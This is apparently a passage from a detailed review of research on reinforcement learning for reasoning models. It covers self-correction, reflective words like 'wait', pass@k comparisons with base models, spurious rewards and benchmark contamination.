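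The survey also gives "accuracy" figures for Codeforces, a programming competition, of 89.0% for o1 and 11.0% for GPT-4o. These are almost certainly percentiles, the share of human competitors that each model beat. DeepSeek's tables report both percentiles and chess-style ratings for the same competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 differ by 417 rating points and 38 percentile points, while R1-Zero and o1 differ by 617 rating points but only 16 percentile points. Many human competitors have ratings near the middle of the range, so if a model's rating rises at a constant rate, its percentile will rise quickly as it passes them and then more slowly.

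Even a perfectly measured score couldn't establish that a model plans or reflects, because the model might score higher by making fewer arithmetic errors, as Wang and colleagues see in the first phase. Researchers have to read what a model writes to find out whether it plans, and look inside the network to find out whether planning is emergent in the mechanistic sense. Berti and colleagues adopt this mechanistic standard early in the survey, but outside researchers can't apply it to o1 or o3 because OpenAI has not released their parameters.

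The remaining sense of emergence, the training sense, appears in the survey's later section on deception and other harmful behaviours. That section explicitly separates emergence from model size and uses the word for any ability that develops implicitly. The claim about reasoning models is much more plausible under this definition, but it depends on what the developers taught the models. OpenAI has not disclosed whether o1 or o3 learned from worked examples of self-correction before or during reinforcement learning, although DeepSeek has disclosed this for R1-Zero.

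## Is the self-correction new, and does it help?

R1-Zero's aha moment is evidence about reinforcement learning only if the base model did not already reconsider its answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked this for several smaller base models in a 2025 blog post, *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. They gave each model 500 MATH problems, sampled eight answers to each at a range of temperatures (which control how random the sampling is), and searched the answers for phrases that suggest reflection. Every model family except Llama 3 used such phrases before any reinforcement learning.

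The post did not cover DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that became R1-Zero. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran that model on 500 MATH problems with R1-Zero's prompt and found self-reflection in its answers too. One answer, about Pascal's triangle, included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

They left "wait" off their list of phrases because it produced too many false alarms, and kept 15 stricter ones such as "recheck" and "think again". Even these produced some false alarms, as when one model wrote "increase k and check again" as a step in an ordinary search through values of k. GPT-4o-mini therefore judged the answers as well, and an answer counted as showing reflection only if both methods agreed. A problem counted if just one of its eight answers did, so the result shows that the base model could reflect but gives little evidence of how often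 it did. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have elicited an existing habit, making it more common.

Liu and colleagues also question whether longer answers are a sign of reflection. GRPO, as usually implemented, divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. If two wrong answers have the same advantage of −1, each token of a 1,000-token answer is pushed by −0.001 and each token of a 4,000-token answer by only −0.00025. Long wrong answers are therefore penalised less per token, and the model can drift towards them without reasoning any better. When they removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer and accuracy did not fall. But the length bias can't easily explain all of R1-Zero's growth in answer length, because its correct answers were about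 eight times as long as the base model's, and among correct answers the same division favours short ones.

### Reflection during pre-training

Self-correction begins during pre-training, the initial training on text, according to Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). The company tested 40 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo-2, an open family of models with 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters, on six sets of problems covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. In one version, the prompt contained a chain of thought with a planted error, followed by "Wait,". In the other, the flawed chain of thought was the model's own earlier attempt.

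In tests with planted errors, models recovered at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, and they recovered more often as training went on. Early in its training, after 198 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote, "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

Models had much more trouble correcting their own errors. Only 154 of the 240 combinations included a recovery, even though one success in a set of dozens or hundreds of problems was enough to count. Accuracy correlated only loosely with training compute (0.09 to 0.69, depending on the problem set). How often the models said that something was wrong correlated more closely with compute (0.49 to 0.88). They apparently learn to say that they have made a mistake before they learn to fix it. The test was hard, though, because the researchers kept only problems that every checkpoint of a given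 size had got wrong.

They also tested what "Wait," does, by comparing it with no trigger and with "Wait, I made a mistake". The results on grade-school word problems with planted errors fit a simple formula:

accuracy = e × (accuracy when told of a mistake) + (1 − e) × (accuracy without a trigger and without any mention of an error)

Here e is the share of answers in which "Wait," leads the model to point out an error, and it grows during pre-training. When the model points out an error, it performs about as well as if someone had told it there was one.

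The experiment shows what a partly trained model can do after someone else has written "Wait,". It is weaker evidence about what the model does unprompted. Models did increasingly recover from flawed reasoning without any trigger, but the study counts every right answer that follows flawed reasoning as reflection, and a model could also reach the right answer by ignoring the flawed text.

### Four habits and the Countdown game

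If reinforcement learning amplifies existing habits, models that start with more of them should gain more from it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way for 250 steps. Both started with low scores. Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate at around step 30, and it finished at about 60%, against 30% for Llama.

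The researchers had GPT-4o-mini look for four habits in the models' answers:

- Verification is checking a result along the way.
- Backtracking is dropping an approach that isn't working and trying another.
- Subgoal setting is splitting the problem into smaller steps.
- Backward chaining is working from the target back to the starting numbers.

Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama even before training, and it verified and backtracked more as its score rose. Llama did little of either throughout training. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of the habits than the small one but still rarely backtracked.

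So far this is a correlation between two models that differ in many ways. To test for causation, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits, briefly trained Llama on them, which they call priming, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama improved as much as Qwen or more when the priming solutions included backtracking. As a control, the researchers primed it with empty chains of thought, or with chains of the same length full of placeholder text. It reached only 30–35% in these runs, so extra length alone didn't help.

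Most surprisingly, Llama did just as well when primed only with solutions that ended in a wrong answer as when primed with correct ones. The examples therefore probably didn't work by teaching Llama the answers. Errors in the reasoning may still be harmful, because a Countdown attempt can miss the target and still contain correct arithmetic and sensible decisions to abandon an approach, and the later reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. Llama seems to have needed a way of searching, which the reward could then refine. When Gandhi and colleagues primed it with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and reduced the other two.

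The examples came from the same game as the test, so the researchers also tried more general training text. They took mathematical web pages rich in the four habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with written-out reasoning and answers, and trained Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of this text. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama did about as well as Qwen. A control version trained on the same amount of mathematical text that showed few of the habits improved much less.

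This control matters because mathematical text can also help a model by teaching it mathematics. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the same Llama model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 3.3% to 6.8%. When the model had first trained on mathematical web pages, reinforcement learning raised its average from 6.0% to 14.8%. Their result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from knowledge of mathematics and how much from habits of reasoning. The control in the Countdown experiment suggests that the habits help independently of the knowledge, at least in a game that needs little mathematical knowledge.

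This is the best evidence that checking and backtracking help a model learn, though it comes from one game and small models. It also makes the behaviour look less emergent, because Llama acquired the habits from examples and Qwen had them before the experiment began.

### Do changes of strategy raise accuracy?

Even if reflection helps a model learn, it may not improve the answers in which it appears. Liu and colleagues took problems on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the problems, the reflective answers were no more accurate. That is roughly what one would expect if reflection made no difference, although the count doesn't measure how large the differences were.

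d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined the question on a much larger scale. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour (a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles aside to free a car), and two larger models on mathematics only. They tested the small model at 20 checkpoints and the larger ones at 10, with four temperatures and eight answers per problem, which produced more than a million chains of thought.

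An answer counted as containing a shift only if it had both a verbal cue, such as "wait" or "this fails because", and a real change of plan, such as a new method or the rejection of an earlier hypothesis. GPT-4o classified whether the plan had changed, and its classifications agreed well with those of human raters (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Shifts appeared in 6.31% of all answers.

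| Model and task | Answers with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

The paper's main comparison for the small model (2.57% accuracy with a shift, 16.44% without) is misleading because more than four-fifths of the shifts come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solves with or without a shift. The mathematics rows are more informative, and they still show a large gap.

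But a model is more likely to change its plan when the plan is failing, so harder problems would produce more shifts and more wrong answers even if the shifts did no harm. When the researchers compared answers to the same problem, the gap in mathematics for the small model shrank from about 18 points to 8. Even on the same problem, an attempt that starts badly is more likely both to contain a "wait" and to end badly, so the remaining 8 points don't show that shifting made the answers worse. They do count against the idea that a shift is usually a moment of insight, and the results for shifts were no better later in training.

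d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also set a stricter test for an aha moment. Earlier checkpoints must have failed the problem and rarely shifted on it, and answers with a shift at the current checkpoint must be more accurate than its answers overall. Only 1.79% of samples passed.

The setup may have made shifts look worse than they are. Mathematics answers were limited to 750 tokens, while R1-Zero often wrote thousands, so a model that started again halfway could reach the limit before finishing. Training also improved these models only modestly (the small one went from 31% to 35% in mathematics), so they are not close replicas of R1-Zero. The paper includes DeepSeek-R1, but gives its shift rate as at most 0.25% in the text and 4.96% in a table, so that comparison is hard to use.

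### Why an outside prompt to reconsider helped

The same researchers then prompted the small model to reconsider its answers by asking again and adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% in mathematics, but by less than half a percentage point in crosswords and hardly at all in Rush Hour.

They also measured the model's uncertainty by the entropy of its next-token probabilities. The gains were larger for the fifth of answers with the highest entropy. Spontaneous shifts, by contrast, did not reliably help even when entropy was high.

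One reason for the difference is that the outside prompt came after every answer, right or wrong, so the result isn't skewed by models' tendency to shift when they are already failing. Another may be that the model's first answers in mathematics were wrong about twice as often as they were right, which left more answers to correct than to get wrong. After the prompt, 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong, about 23% of each group. In crosswords, about 62% of the right answers became wrong.

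A model that could tell its right answers from its wrong ones would keep many more of the right ones. Reconsidering helped here because more of the initial answers were wrong than right, which is most likely when the model is uncertain. The main comparison also doesn't include a second attempt with a neutral prompt, so some of the gain may come from giving the model more room to reason.

### Banning "wait"

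Other researchers have removed the reflective words to see what happens. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, used a method called NoWait, which makes it almost impossible for a model to produce "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "check" and about a dozen other words. They compared it with prompting the model to skip its reasoning altogether. These are the scores on AIME 2025, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

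| Model | Normal | Words banned | Told to skip reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 66.7% (15,240) | 68.0% (10,548) | 40.0% (8,167) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 59.3% (16,257) | 62.7% (12,490) | 31.3% (5,549) |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.7% (14,987) | 64.4% (12,930) | 20.0% (2,165) |

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each change in accuracy from banning the words amounts to about one problem or less. Across three mathematics tests, the ban shortened the chains of thought by 13–31%, with similarly small changes in accuracy. Models that work with images sometimes lost more accuracy. For example, Kimi-VL fell from 34.75% to 27.5% on one visual test, while its answers became 60% shorter.

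A second study, *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), penalised eight such words instead of banning them. This cut about 1,000 tokens per answer and reduced accuracy only slightly. The study also found that inserting a single "wait" could make another "wait" about 100 times more likely over the following tokens. A chain of thought that repeats "wait" many times may therefore contain only one real doubt.

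Both methods have an advantage separate from the quality of the reasoning. In the NoWait tests, an answer that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens counted as wrong, so shortening it could turn a failure into a success. That gain could hide some of the harm caused by losing useful checks.

### Reflective words and actual checking

A model can check its work without saying "wait", so none of this shows that checking is useless. Under NoWait, Qwen3-32B still rejected one of its solutions to an equation as invalid. In the Countdown experiment, Qwen at first wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found one that worked, which would appear in a word count as a decline in checking.

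This objection is right about the words, but it weakens DeepSeek's count of reflective words as evidence that R1-Zero learned to check its work just as much as it weakens the NoWait results as evidence that checking doesn't matter. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, reports that one model used "Wait" 0.3 times per answer before reinforcement learning and 5.7 times after, but that inserting such words into the base model's answers by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of training.

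Some researchers now have another model judge the behaviour directly. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) uses GPT-4o for this alongside a keyword count, with a version of the four habits that replaces backward chaining with trying every case. Using a model as a judge is an improvement, but the judgement is still based only on what the reasoning model wrote. The illusion-of-insight study required both a real change of plan and a verbal cue, so it did more than count words but would have missed silent corrections.

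### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

A more direct test is to cut the reasoning short and see whether the answer changes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned this into a measure called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). For a chain of T tokens, they stop after the first k, force the model to answer, and record the probability p_k of the answer it gave after the full chain. Then

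CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose the model ends up 95% sure of its answer. If it was already 95% sure before it wrote anything, CIR is 0. If its probability stays at 5% until the very end, CIR is about 0.71 (measured in bits, with a maximum of 1), and if it jumps from 5% to 95% halfway through, CIR is about 0.36.

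Their second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could reach an answer from the reasoning alone. They delete the answer from the chain of thought and ask GPT-4o-mini to work it out, once with the original question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which the two answers match. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with steps missing, but a low score is a clear sign that the reasoning is vague.

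Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final result. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18, so the model's answer was more or less fixed before it began to reason. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Tasks that started with higher scores also tended to end with higher ones, much as the Countdown models did best when they already had useful habits.

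To check that the reasoning was dispensable, they trained the model again to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended low, this model did about as well as the one trained with reasoning, scoring 5 points higher on average. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the model trained with reasoning scored 18 points higher.

These models are small, and they can learn to solve many of the puzzles without writing anything down. In competition mathematics, by contrast, the models in the AIME 2025 table above scored 27 to 47 points lower when told to skip their reasoning, a far larger drop than banning the reflective words caused. The comparison is imperfect, because these models had learned to work with long chains of thought and the researchers gave them fewer tokens when they skipped their reasoning. Still, it suggests that written reasoning helps much more when a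 problem is too hard to answer at once.

Yu and colleagues also found two ways to make a model rely more on its written reasoning. For eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, they first trained the model on a few worked explanations from o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model. With 64 examples per run, CIR reached about 0.4 after reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 without the examples, and accuracy rose too. The other method needs no examples and adds CIR or SR to the reward. Rewarding either one generally raised both, while accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward, so two models can be equally accurate even though only one relies on its written reasoning.

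## Could the base model already solve these problems?

Reflection in base models doesn't show that they can solve the problems that reasoning models solve, because a model can regularly recheck its work and still get most hard problems wrong. One way to test whether they can is to compare the two models' pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, using a large k so that even rare successes count.

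Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on many models. They concluded, in a strong form of the elicitation thesis, that current training doesn't enable models to solve anything fundamentally new, and that the base model, given enough attempts, solves more problems than the trained one.

### The pass@k crossover

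Most of the trained models came from other teams. Yue and colleagues compared each one with the model it had started from.

| Task | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, Olympiad, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 |
| Coding | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
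| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

For coding and images, the starting models weren't pure base models, because open projects in those areas usually start from models that have had some further training.

The researchers drew 128 answers per problem on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME and AMC (another American competition). Both models got the same prompt, with no solved examples. If c of the n answers to a problem are right, the chance that a random k of them include at least one right answer is

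pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With one right answer in 128, pass@1 is 0.8%, pass@64 is 50% and pass@128 is 100%.

The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Two models known for high AIME scores also lost their lead as the number of attempts grew: Oat-Zero-7B, which Liu and colleagues had trained with their modified GRPO, and DAPO-32B. Both had started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024.

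Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model had solved at least once. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23. The trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved, but missed four that it had.

These lists depend on the number of attempts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, point out that if a model fails a problem in all n attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). That is 2.3% for 128 failures and 0.3% for 1,024. So the trained model may still be able to solve the problems it "lost", though very rarely, and the starting model may already have been able to solve the one "gained" through training.

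### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one on 20% of attempts and the harder one on 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%.

| Attempts (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 16 | 62% | 51% |
| 64 | 86% | 53% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

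The trained model is four times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at nine attempts. The improvement on the easier problem makes no difference at large k, because the base model would solve it anyway. The small drop on the harder problem barely lowers accuracy at k = 1 but lowers it greatly at k = 256. According to Wang and colleagues, the published crossovers occur because training pushes success rates towards 100% on some problems and towards zero on others.

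Training plausibly neglects the harder problem because too few of the sampled groups contain a right answer. Yue and colleagues sampled 8 answers per problem in their own training runs. With a success rate of 2%, a group of 8 contains a right answer only 15% of the time, so GRPO usually learns nothing from that problem, while it keeps changing the same parameters to suit other problems. A group of 32 would contain a right answer 48% of the time. When the researchers used groups of 32, pass@128 improved, but the base model still scored higher.

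They also tracked one GRPO run as it went on. It used 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and they held back another 821 for testing:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
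| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 test problems than before, given 256 attempts at each. Most of that loss came after step 150, when single-attempt accuracy on the test problems was barely improving. Each step used 128 problems, so by the end of training the model had seen each training problem nearly 30 times, and some of the loss may be ordinary overfitting to a small set.

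Of the six algorithms the researchers compared, one, Reinforce++, solved slightly more of the test problems than the base model at 256 attempts (69.7% against 69.1%). The differences among the six were small, and all left a gap of more than 40 percentage points between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. So even on the elicitation view, these algorithms make reliable only a fraction of what the base model can occasionally do.

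The trained model gives less varied answers than the base model, but this explains only part of the gap between them. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, the gap narrowed slightly but didn't close.

### Are the solutions themselves old?

Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model solves the same problems in new ways. They took 16 of its answers to each of two AIME problems and measured their perplexity (average unpredictability per token) under the base model. The perplexity was as low as that of the answers the base model is most likely to give, which suggests that the trained model was not solving these two problems in new ways.

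This evidence is weak, both because it covers only two problems and because averaging over tokens can hide a decisive step. If a 1,000-token answer contains a single token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million, that token raises the answer's perplexity by only about 1.4%. The whole answer can therefore have low perplexity even though the base model would almost never have generated that token.

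Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. DeepSeek made a distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by training it on solutions from R1, and its pass@k was above the base model's at every k. This control shows that further training can widen coverage in a model of this size and that pass@k at large k can detect it. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation brings in reasoning patterns from outside, whereas reinforcement learning works only with what the model already samples. But R1 had itself learned by reinforcement learning, from a base model with 671 billion parameters. These experiments didn't include R1-Zero and its base, so they don't show whether R1's reasoning patterns were new to that base model.

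### A model whose training text is known

With Qwen or Llama, outsiders can't check whether a solution was in the training text. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this by training their own small models, of 150 million or 1 billion parameters, from scratch. They used general mathematical text and up to three sets of solved problems, each in its own recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 present solutions as programs in two different styles, while OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. They could therefore tell from an answer's format which set the model was imitating.

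They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In one run with a 150-million-parameter model, the answers went from a mix of all three formats to almost entirely TinyGSM's during the first pass through the problems, which was also when accuracy rose most. Accuracy under majority voting over 64 answers rose by about 5 points, while pass@64 fell towards the end of training. This matches the pattern Yue and colleagues found, here in a model whose training data is fully public.

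Reinforcement learning usually shifted the model toward the format in which it had been most accurate, even if that format was not the most common. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, and still switched to TinyGSM. But when the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the original training, a model with a similar starting mix switched to OpenMathInstruct1, although its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate. Overall accuracy fell, so reinforcement learning can evidently amplify a less accurate format.

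A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model preserved some of the other formats and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same single-attempt accuracy. Yue and colleagues used a weaker penalty and found the opposite effect: it lowered pass@128. The two experiments differ in model, algorithm and data, so the effect of the penalty on coverage remains unclear.

Reinforcement learning also improved the accuracy of a model trained only on TinyGSM, so choosing a format wasn't the only source of improvement. However, these are tiny models on easy problems, and choosing among three styles of answer is much simpler than finding an approach to an olympiad problem.

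### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the training may not need accurate rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with worse and worse substitutes. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
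|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model tended to give | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each answer had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct marking.

Shao and colleagues traced much of this to the model's use of code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and made up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without it. After training with any of the poor rewards, about 90% or more of its answers contained code. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of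 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

Random rewards push each answer up as often as down, but they can still favour some habits, apparently because clipping makes likely tokens likelier. Clipping is GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability may move before further pushes in the same direction stop counting. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with a limit of 20%. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach the upper limit at 1.02, which is impossible, so the limit never stops it from rising. It can fall past the lower limit of 0.68, where only upward pushes count, so the net effect is upward. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so it has no such upward bias.

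When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably helped, and individual runs got better or worse by chance. The first version of their paper, *Spurious Rewards*, still left the exact mechanism to future work, but the later conference abstract gives clipping as the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly reports that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how random the model's output is.

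Correct rewards still seem to matter, because this effect largely disappeared outside the Qwen family. The OLMo models improved significantly only with correct answers, and the Llama models gained little or got worse with the poor rewards. Even in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards seem to have an additional effect. They first increased the use of code, as the other rewards did, and then reduced it as the model got better at reasoning in words. They also still helped when the researchers rewarded only answers without code.

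### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues explain the Qwen results differently, arguing that the model had already seen the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete questions. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%, respectively. On LiveMathBench problems from May 2025, which were too new to be in Qwen's training text, Qwen completed none exactly and answered 2% correctly.

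The same test found memorisation of AIME 2024 (20% of problems completed exactly) but found none of AIME 2025. Shao's results fit this well. On AIME 2024, random and wrong rewards each raised scores by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, the substitutes for correct rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

To rule out memorisation, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave little or no lasting gain, and rewarding inaccurate answers quickly ruined the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, meaning test problems in the training text, explains the success of spurious rewards.

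The conclusion is probably right for part of the effect, but arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in other ways. The arithmetic answers had many decimal places, so the researchers gave partial credit for close answers, which the original experiments did not. A change of method may also help less with random arithmetic. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which memorised answers can't explain, but stopped writing code when they put the problem in a different story. The model seems to have memorised a method that it uses when the wording is familiar, which is somewhere between recall and reasoning.

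*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall after training with spurious rewards. For these tests, it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, so it partly assumes the memorisation it sets out to explain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues against contamination because none of its training datasets are among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This is little evidence of whether the model had seen the test problems, which is what Wu and colleagues measured.

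Some of the gains may also come from underestimating the base model's score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models score much worse on MATH-500 when questions are in the official chat format, and that much of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to its score without that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by Shao's team, reports that a prompt of meaningless filler text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who re-examined the baselines in several such papers, argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat putting a few solved examples in the prompt, which requires no training. Many claims of improved reasoning fail this test if the starting score is 15 or 20 points too low.

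Contamination also weakens the case for the elicitation thesis, whose proponents usually cite results from spurious rewards as support. If a base model has memorised part of AIME 2024, its success after hundreds of attempts may be recall, and the crossover would overstate what the model can work out. Memorisation can't fully explain the crossover, though, because Yue and colleagues also found it in Llama-3.1-8B, which showed little sign of memorisation.

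Wu and colleagues also claim that correct rewards took Qwen past the base model's limit on the arithmetic problems. But they defined that limit as the base model's best result in only 16 attempts, and many of the crossovers Yue and colleagues report occurred at more than 16 attempts.

### Counting only sound reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses uniformly has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right each time, so over 1,024 guesses it hits the right answer with probability

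1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 64%

AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a pass@1024 of 64%. With 128 guesses the figure is only 12%, so guessing matters most at large sample counts, where the base model's lead over the trained model is most impressive. Guessing probably also favours the base model, because its answers vary more than those of a trained model, which tends to repeat the same few.

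Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore propose CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. This metric uses the same formula as pass@k, but counts an attempt as a success only if the answer is correct and the chain of thought is accurate and complete. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, which Yue and colleagues had also studied. They used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 to judge each chain several times.

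With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up again. With the stricter measure, the trained model was ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training cutoff. When Wen and colleagues read the answers themselves, they often found that the base model had reached the right number through faulty reasoning.

The base and trained models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC, because the base model also soon reached sound solutions, either by working them out or remembering them. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues think this is because Minerva contains many physics questions with free-form answers, while the model had trained only on mathematics with whole-number answers.

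They also offer a proof that rewarding answers favours sound reasoning. Let α be the chance that a sound chain ends in the right answer, β the chance that an unsound one does, and q the share of chains that are sound. With large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

sound chains: (1 − q)(α − β)/σ

unsound chains: −q(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and q = 0.2, these come to about +1.46 and −0.36, so sound reasoning becomes more common. The argument requires α to be greater than β, which is likely in general but can fail on problems where a model has a faulty shortcut that gives the right answer. It also requires some sound chains to begin with, so the proof is compatible with the elicitation thesis, and the case against that thesis rests on the AIME results.

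Those results depend on the judge. Running it more than once on each answer reduces random errors, and Wen and colleagues report the results under lenient and strict voting rules. But repetition wouldn't remove a consistent bias toward answers in R1's thorough style, and a judge that marks incomplete reasoning as wrong could easily underestimate a base model that skips steps.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the guessing problem and checked some answers by hand. They removed AIME 2024 problems that Qwen2.5-7B could occasionally answer without reasoning, then read the responses that correctly answered the hardest remaining problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six solved problems they could judge clearly, and the trained model had one for four of six. The sample is small, and the model is smaller than the one Wen and colleagues tested, but the results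 show that not all of the base model's successes after many attempts are lucky guesses.

Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in coding. This result is harder to explain by guessing, because a program that passes every test is almost impossible to write by chance.

### Longer training and broader tasks

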